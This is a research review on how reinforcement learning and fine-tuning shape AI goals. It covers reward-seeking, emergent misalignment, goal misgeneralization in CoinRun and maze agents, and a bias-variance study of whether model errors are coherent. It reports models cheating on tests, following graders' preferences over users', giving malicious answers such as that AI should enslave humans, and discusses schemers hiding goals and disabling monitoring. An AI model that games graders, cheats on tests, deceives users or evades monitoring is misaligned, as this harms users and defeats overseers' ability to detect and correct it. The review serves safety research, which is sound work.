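If RL can produce reward-seekers, it would help to know which kinds do. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that breaks down changes in how common a trait is during RL into the training pressures that cause them. This lets researchers measure pressures they had mostly discussed qualitatively. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

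A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each update in an environment multiplies the weight of every strategy that works there by 1.01, and training runs for 1,000 updates. A local habit, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. With a single environment, both grow by the same factor, so the local habit stays 1,000 times as common. If the updates are split evenly across ten environments, each local habit gets 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7, while the general strategy gets all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000. The general strategy ends up nearly eight times as common as any local habit. In real RL, it would grow more slowly at first because the model would rarely try it.

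*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

This is a reason to expect RL on many tasks to produce something more unified than a collection of tricks, but a weaker reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. Reading instructions carefully and doing what the user meant is also a general strategy, as is checking one's work. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these strategies only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or where reward-seeking is easier to learn. Varied training can expose a misgeneralized goal, as it did in CoinRun, but it can't expose a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards.

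Training with faulty graders can make a model follow graders' preferences more strongly. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, even though the preferences were about things like coding style. Training in one kind of cheating had apparently made the model more attentive to graders in general.

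### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can have similarly broad effects without any reward. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others suggested that the user try something dangerous.

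In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and fine-tuning on the same code didn't produce broad misalignment. The misalignment therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, not just on the code. Unlike helping a teacher, deceiving a user who trusts you is typical of a malicious character. This fits the view that fine-tuning selects among the personas a network learned in pretraining.

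Fine-tuning on harmful data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got up to 40% misaligned answers by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. They describe 99% of the answers as "coherent", meaning only that the answers made sense. A model that is malicious in 40% of its answers and harmless in the rest is unlikely to be pursuing one stable goal.

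It is puzzling that the model learns to be bad in general, since giving bad medical advice and behaving normally otherwise would fit the examples just as well. In work published in 2025 and extended in 2026 as *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions. They could produce the narrow one, but only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. Then they measured how each solution behaved:

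- The general solution reached a lower loss on the bad advice, so gradient descent had a reason to prefer it.
- It held up better when they disturbed the weights.
- It had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it uses a distinction that was already important to the network.

A general change pushes every answer in the same direction, while the narrow change must also detect whether the subject is medicine. The general change is easier to learn for a network that can already write both helpful and malicious characters. The two-weight traffic example was different because gradient descent had no existing concepts to build on.

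The two kinds of broad effect can also occur together. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work in which training models to cheat openly on tasks increased misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. A partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. This narrows the gap between what its developers appear to want and what they reward. As with the security class, the same action then implies something different about the character performing it.

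These results support Alex Turner's point that training strengthens whatever computations produced an action, so one has to ask what those computations were. They are also evidence that the resulting habits can be broader than the training task. A model fine-tuned on insecure code had no reward to seek, yet it became malicious on subjects that the examples never mentioned.

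## Small trained agents tested outside their training conditions

Researchers have a full list of the situations a small agent met in training on a simple video game, because they built every level, whereas nobody has such a list for a large language model. They can change one thing in a new level and check whether the agent loses its skill or keeps the skill and uses it for something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues show both failures in one game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they change the contrast of the screen image, the agent plays badly. When they move the object it is supposed to collect, it plays well but goes to the wrong place, which is called goal misgeneralization. "Coherent" here mostly means pursuing one goal across different situations, though one study below measures preference coherence instead.

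### The coin in CoinRun

The same team first published its results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, the team used RL to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to a coin, its only source of reward. The coin was at the far right in every training level, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end took the same moves. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it was in the way.

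Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment on 50,000 new levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. The trained agent could have done better solely because it was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

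Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The method compares the new levels with the old ones and proposes two candidate goals, without using any new rewards. After a person picked the right goal and the agent trained on it in the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of cases, which was a real improvement.

It is debatable whether "run right" is a goal at all. Koch and colleagues use a loose standard, counting a system as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They don't assume that the network represents the goal internally, and one of their tests suggests that this agent had no single goal to represent. Its network has two outputs, an actor that picks the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but the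 agent doesn't use them when it plays. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Koch and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases, the agent ran through the wall and kept going right, whereas an actor aiming for what the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

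The developers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but its critic assigned a high value to being at the wall, and its actor moved right. The agent's behaviour is closer to a robust habit than to steering towards a particular outcome.

The team later tried to make the distinction exact. If agents and mere devices are equally likely to begin with, then

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

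In a grid of squares, "agent" means an average over systems that each head for a particular square, with some random moves. "Device" means an average over fixed rules that choose a move based on whatever is directly ahead. An agent would produce a path that heads efficiently to the goal's old location with a probability of about e^−14.1, and a device would with a probability of about e^−30, so the odds favour an agent by about 8 million to 1. A path that mostly wandered at random had only a 7% chance of coming from an agent. The formula thus distinguishes a wrong goal from lost skill. But these paths came from scripts written to imitate each kind of failure, so the result doesn't settle which kind of system the CoinRun agent is.

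### How much variety is enough

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. At 2%, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level only about a third as often as before, and this failure became rarer as the share rose. Agents died or got stuck somewhat more often. Critics of counting arguments cite this result as a fix, which overstates the improvement at 2%.

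Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a small share of such levels might not be enough. In their example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Suppose each maze is scored from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other mazes, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some distance ε of the best possible average score. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a mouse that always goes to the corner.

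With α at 1% and ε at 2%, the training score does not rule this out. If the cheese is then away from the corner in 90% of the mazes where people use the mouse, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 each time it goes to the corner instead, it will lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem proves only that this can happen and deliberately does not address which of the acceptable solutions gradient descent tends to find. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels was enough to make this kind of failure much less common.

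Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels with the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's actual score. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then train mostly on levels where the cheese is in an unusual place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result against such an adversary is also within ε of the best score on any other mix of the same levels. In their experiments, regret-based training methods misgeneralized less than training on randomly chosen levels, though some of them still misgeneralized. The method also needs a way to build the unusual levels and a correct reward in them. Both are easy to provide in a maze but much harder for a task such as running a company's accounts.

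### Keys, colours and luck

Other environments gave similar results. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The number of keys had limited the reward in training, and the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to the reward.

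Sometimes the right generalization is unclear. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result more closely by training over 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrinks the picture before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many of the same 100 agents chose the line while others still chose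 the gem, and both groups navigated the maze equally well.

The likely explanation is that the picture reaches the network as separate red, green and blue layers, and yellow appears in both the red and green layers. An agent that has learned to find its target in the green layer can detect a green line but not a red one. On a black background, the strength of an agent's preference for green over red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the strength of its preference for the gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour came from an arbitrary choice of which layer to read. In the two-weight traffic program, too, the starting point determined which of several equally good solutions training reached.

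Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each of them 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A developer who trains only one model may therefore get one that is unusual for its training method, and nobody can afford to retrain the largest models 500 times to check.

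### Whether the choices fit one ranking

The experiments so far each test one or two changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 maze agents in 276 unfamiliar settings. Each agent had learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most had then learned to reach a second. In the tests, each maze contained two objects, often ones the agent had never been rewarded for reaching. Some objects had a colour or shape that was absent from training. Brown and Young recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

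They wanted to know whether these choices fit one ranking, in a version of preference coherence that allows for some randomness. Each object gets a score, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. No such scores could describe an agent that favoured A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these choices never came up in training, so training had not required this consistency.

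This result is the best evidence from small agents against the expectation that unfamiliar situations produce erratic behaviour. However, it doesn't require a sophisticated agent, because a network that moves towards whatever most resembles its old targets would also give every object a stable score.

The scores depended on the whole history of training, not just its last stage. Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's score is the sum of its features' scores, and training raises the scores of the target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that this level is 4, all features start at 0 and all are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises red to 2 and cross to 2. If the next target is a red plus sign, red already contributes 2, so training adds only 2 more, split equally between red and plus. Red ends at 3, plus at 1, and cross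 stays at 2. The agent will then choose a blue cross over a blue plus 73% of the time, although it trained on the plus more recently.

The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network confusing one feature with another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable numbers to 298 agents with 4.8 million weights each. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the worked example suggests. In these mazes, shape generally affected the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Koch and colleagues saw. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

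### How hard the examples were to find

Published cases of goal misgeneralization are weak evidence of how common it is, because researchers picked them for being clear. Rohin Shah and colleagues, who collected further cases in 2022, describe the CoinRun videos on their website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, as "cherry-picked". In one of their cases, an agent that learned by following an expert partner through a course kept following when the partner led it the wrong way. In another, a language model that had learned to ask for the values of unknown quantities before doing a sum asked a question even when there were no unknowns.

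In a reply collected in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Shah said that some examples, including the agent that followed its partner, took no coaxing, while a game with monsters took a lot. The researchers wanted an agent that collects shields during short training games and keeps collecting them in longer games, when it should be picking apples. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so they made the monsters faster. At another point it didn't learn to plan a path at all. For a related game, they never found an RL method that worked on the original design, so they had to simplify the game.

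They dropped other ideas altogether. They had guessed that a language model trained to summarize news might treat stating facts as a goal and invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but as Shah remembered it, it did odd things rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah agreed that competent misgeneralization was not the default for the systems of the time, but expected that to change as systems became more general.

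The difference between the maze agents and the news summarizer is expected, given how they were trained. The maze agents learned a single task from scratch by RL and were rewarded only for reaching an object. Training a model to predict text involves no such reward. The high rates of goal pursuit in mazes therefore can't be extrapolated to language models, although the RL that now follows pretraining makes the gap smaller than it was in 2022.

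### Plans inside game-playing networks

The CoinRun network had no memory and saw one picture at a time, so it could not carry a plan from one step to the next. Other game-playing networks seem to plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela, which can suggest a move without the usual search through possible continuations. They replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a slightly different position. Replacing the activity for the square of a future move damaged the network's choice of its present move unusually badly. A simple readout of the internal activity also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The study used positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, and the network had been trained to match the results of an explicit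 search, so its training target already reflected look-ahead.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million weights that had learned the game by RL, with no search built in. It solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move. Without them, it sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, apparently using the time to compute, even though every step reduced its reward. Simple readouts of its internal state predicted its future moves, and using the same readouts to change that state changed its later moves.

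In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a similar agent had an internal map of where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The map formed over several computing steps, and they could change the agent's route by editing the map.

The Sokoban result is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than anything in CoinRun, because the researchers changed the agents' plans and their behaviour changed to match. But the researchers changed only the planned route and left what counted as solving the puzzle the same. The Sokoban agents planned for the goal they had been trained on. Koch and colleagues did not test whether the CoinRun agent, which went after the wrong thing, planned ahead at all.

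## Running the same model many times: do its errors repeat?

Researchers can ask a large language model the same question many times and check whether its mistakes repeat, since they can't change the one thing that never varied in training, as they can with a maze agent. A model with a stable wrong goal should err in the same direction every time, while a model without one might err differently on each attempt. This section uses "coherent" in its narrowest sense, to describe errors, although the idea grew out of a claim about goals.

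### Are more intelligent things less coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned an assumption behind many warnings about AI, that a system far more intelligent than humans would also pursue a single goal far more consistently. People are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and keep changing their minds about what they want. The essay generalizes from this to a "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

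To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them chose 60 entities from among machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. The coherence question had three versions: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining mess. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

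Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. People may also mistake a plan they can't follow for disorder. Crows, for example, might seem less coherent than sea anemones only because we understand less of what crows do.

On the forum LessWrong, commenters on the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested other explanations. The raters may have judged simpler behaviour to be more coherent. An oak tree's behaviour is easier to explain than a rat's, even though the oak won't pull a lever to get water when it is dry. The choice of organizations may also have created a pattern that doesn't exist in general. If organizations become well known by being either clever or well run, the list will leave out those that are neither, and the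 clever ones on it will look badly run by comparison.

The main objection is that the ranking, even if correct, is not reassuring. Humans may be much less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas in enormous numbers by pouring bleach down the drain, usually without noticing. The difference in power is what matters to the weaker party. Sohl-Dickstein notes in his own caveats that a system's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If raw capability grows tenfold while that share falls from 0.9 to 0.5, effective capability still grows more than fivefold.

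So even a perfectly reliable survey could have shown that the failures of more intelligent systems will look less like the pursuit of a single goal, but not that those systems will be harmless. Sohl-Dickstein expects such failures to be easier to notice in time, because an incoherent system misbehaves at every stage of its development, whereas a system with a stable wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with what people want.

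### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of errors. They start from error = bias² + variance, and their measure for a set of questions is

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Variance here means the differences between runs of the same model, which come from the random choice of tokens and, in some tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt. In textbooks, it usually means the differences between separately trained copies of a model.

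For example, if a question has four options and the first is correct, the right answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0). Each of the model's answers is written the same way, with a 1 for the option it picks. A model that always picks the second option has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). This differs from the right answer by 1 in two places, so bias² is 2. The variance is 0 because the model's answer never changes.

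Now take a model that is right 40% of the time and picks each wrong option 20% of the time. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives

bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

variance = 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72

The total error is 1.2, and 60% of it is variance. The table adds two more cases.

| Behaviour on the question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
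| Random guess among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 40%, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90%, one particular wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Pure guessing scores lower than being right nine times out of ten, which is possible because the score ignores the size of the error.

A model that doesn't know the answer might also name an option at random because the format forces it to choose. Hägele and colleagues therefore asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option. A model that answers 25% for all four options every time has a bias² of 0.75 and no variance. Their main results use a version of the decomposition based on KL divergence instead of squared differences, and they report that both versions show the same patterns.

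For programming tasks, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests the model's code passed. If a test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again.

### Longer attempts and more scattered errors

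Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tests covered difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and had the model answer three times with each set.

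They then grouped the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, or how many actions it took, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length in all the main comparisons, though at different rates. On the software tasks, o3-mini's started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones got more questions right.

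Some of the questions about shutdown and similar matters were open-ended and had no right answer to measure bias against. For these, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread. The spread also generally increased as the reasoning got longer. In one multiple-choice example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

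Question difficulty could explain this result, because models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. There is no particular reason for a stable wrong goal to show up more often because a chemistry question is hard. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* called the result trivial on these grounds. Hägele and colleagues had recognized the problem and held the question fixed by splitting the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy hardly differed.

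This comparison rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model's answers vary more. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several that only a long argument can reach. Any model's long attempts would then end in a wider range of wrong answers because of the question. A model may also write more when it has already become confused.

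The closest thing to an experiment on reasoning length uses a setting, offered by developers, that makes a model reason for longer before it answers. Turning this up improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons at length on its own, the length therefore seems to be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the setting helps because the extra reasoning includes more backtracking and correction. To check this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

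### Larger models

The effect of model size depends on how hard the questions are. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. It stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

The share of error that comes from variance can rise even while bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4 on some hard questions, and a larger one has 0.15 and 0.2. The total error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.35, but the share that is variance has risen from 40% to 57%. This is roughly what happened with the hardest questions. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in all the groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly in the hardest group.

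The original summary emphasized that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this emphasis was selective, and that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. A co-author replied that incoherence clearly increases with size in two of the three kinds of evidence. But those two are the 2023 survey and an experiment with very small networks, so the evidence from language models is mixed. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

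### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues used very small networks to test whether a model first learns the right goal or the ability to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a simple optimizer that takes fixed-length steps downhill towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The bowl was about 50 times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, which makes the descent awkward. They recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step as a string of digits. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million weights.

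Each network then attempted the descent on its own from 4,096 starting points, with 2,048 steps per attempt. The error is mostly bias if the endpoints cluster around the wrong place, and mostly variance if they scatter around the lowest point. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

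The variance in this test comes from comparing different starting points, which makes it slightly different from the variance in the other tests. The networks always chose their most probable digit, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have produced the same path.

Smaller networks also looked more coherent partly because, after a certain number of steps, they could no longer follow the right path and stopped making progress, which limited how far their endpoints spread. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that bias of this kind reflects a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. Every path in the training data led to the same lowest point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a different goal. The experiment shows that a network can aim correctly on average while executing badly, but it can't show how often training on ambiguous data, like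 the coin levels in CoinRun, would produce a network that executes well and aims at the wrong thing.

### What averaging does to the score

Averaging several answers is a standard way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

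In the four-option example, the model that is right 40% of the time has a variance of 0.72. Averaging groups of 32 answers cuts the variance to 0.0225 and leaves bias² at 0.48, so error-incoherence drops from 0.6 to about 0.04. Averaging doesn't change the underlying model, so it can't have given the model a goal.

The same goes for the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on several models repeatedly on the same 20 questions. At a temperature of 0.7, the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 different sequences of actions in five runs. At zero, it took the same sequence every time. Its accuracy was 85% at both settings. A user can thus make a model's behaviour much more repeatable without changing its weights.

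Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because an agent can't send 32 versions of an email and average them. But it can keep random errors from building up by checking its work and fixing mistakes, and training that rewards success on long tasks encourages this.

### What a high score can hide

A nearly perfect model can have an error-incoherence close to 1. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and questions the conclusion that such a model won't coherently pursue goals against human interests. A "Hot Mess" co-author replied that this would still be a much better position. If such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, it would not do so consistently across copies or over time.

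The reply does not hold for rare errors. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and picks the same wrong option the other 1%. Its mistakes are all identical, but its error-incoherence is 0.990. If it spread the same number of mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, the score would be 0.993. The scores are nearly equal because the measure counts any rare departure from a model's usual behaviour as variance. With a million copies in use, the first model would take the same wrong action about 10,000 times. If that action were an attempt to disable monitoring, it would matter a great deal that all the attempts were alike.

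A low score isn't good evidence of a goal either. A model that has learned a false date for a battle will repeat it on every attempt, and that error counts entirely as bias. Hägele and colleagues describe bias-dominated failures as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but ignorance produces them too. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which means their tests were not about the kind of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. But they warn that this gap could dominate the errors of very capable models whose developers reward the wrong thing, since the other sources of error shrink as models improve, so they conclude that research on badly specified rewards matters relatively more.

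Variance also does not distinguish between failures with different causes. On a long task, a model may lose track of an early instruction, never look up a fact it needed, or choose badly despite having all the relevant information. One proposed test is to repeat the crucial instruction just before the decision. If the error goes away, the model had probably lost track of the instruction, and better memory would help more than different values. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate mechanisms, and they agree that incoherent behaviour in more natural settings still needs to be described.

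Critics say the study assumes away the possibility of a schemer, a model that behaves well in tests as part of a plan. A co-author replied that a schemer fits the framework easily because it consistently brings about a specific outcome that nobody wanted, which counts as bias. The definition does cover schemers, but the tests would not reveal one. A capable schemer gives its best answers on a science quiz, so its remaining errors are ordinary mistakes and it scores like an honest model. Its bias would appear only in situations where it acts on its plan, and researchers would need to know what those situations are before they could run them 30 times.

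A commenter on the critical essay offered a better defence of the measure. According to one influential view of AI risk, models will become generally competent before their goals are right. A competent system with a wrong goal has little reason to act at random, so its failures in new situations should be consistent. If it picked a new goal every time, it would keep undoing its own work and wouldn't stay competent for long. Finding that capable models mostly fail inconsistently would therefore count against this view. The commenter was sure of the direction of this evidence but not its strength. The argument seems fair for models that act openly on whatever goals they have, but it doesn't apply to schemers, which hide their goals.

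Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that the study had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They had called the measure "incoherence" in the abstract they submitted to the ICLR conference, and they call it "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In their revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, call the link with long tasks their most robust finding, and add a section on what the framework can't measure. They still predict in the paper that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The tests contained few opportunities to pursue such a goal, so they provide little support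 for the prediction about misaligned goals.

### Agents that succeed every time or fail every time

Other researchers have run agents several times on the same tasks and found a lot of agreement between runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from the non-profit research group METR, reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. These tasks are close to its time horizon, so it succeeded in roughly half of all runs. But it solved about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results only on the remaining third.

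We can roughly estimate error-incoherence from this by counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the agent solves the mixed tasks half the time. For every three tasks, one of each kind, the total error is 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the total variance is 0.25, so error-incoherence is 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. No other success rate on the mixed tasks would make it noticeably higher. If the agent retried the tasks it failed, it would fail again about five times out of six.

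METR normally runs each task only six times, which somewhat exaggerates the agreement between runs. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all six runs more than half the time. The true figure could therefore be higher than 0.17, but the agreement is far too strong to be mostly an accident of small samples.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the reanalysis found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been statistically independent, the figure would have been only about 60%.

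The runs are independent in that they don't influence each other, but they share a task, and tasks that take humans equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. If it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half, the six runs would always agree. The probability that two runs of a task both succeed would be 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. With the thirds METR describes for GPT-5 (always solved, never solved and mixed), and even odds on the mixed tasks, it is about 42%, closer to the second case.

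Older agents show a similar pattern. Mehta cites a test in which GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of single attempts and solved 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, it would have solved fewer than 2% of them all eight times. These results show that the agent is unreliable, but also that its successes are concentrated on certain tasks.

### Different routes, same mistakes

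Mehta's main experiment measured how much an agent's actions vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Agents based on four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and at each step an agent could search for a document, open one or give a final answer. Over ten runs of the same question, an agent took 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model.

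Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two routes, compared with 41% to 65% where they took four or more. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more routes and more mistakes. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the link between routes and accuracy remained for three of the four models but disappeared for Claude, which was already right on most questions. Runs also varied more when routes were longer, as the findings of Hägele and colleagues would suggest.

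Yet taking a vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors, in which an early wrong step leads the agent to a wrong answer and the other runs often make the same mistake. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer. When an agent answered only if three runs agreed, three of the models reached 87% to 88% accuracy but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Requiring agreement barely helped Gemini 3 Pro.

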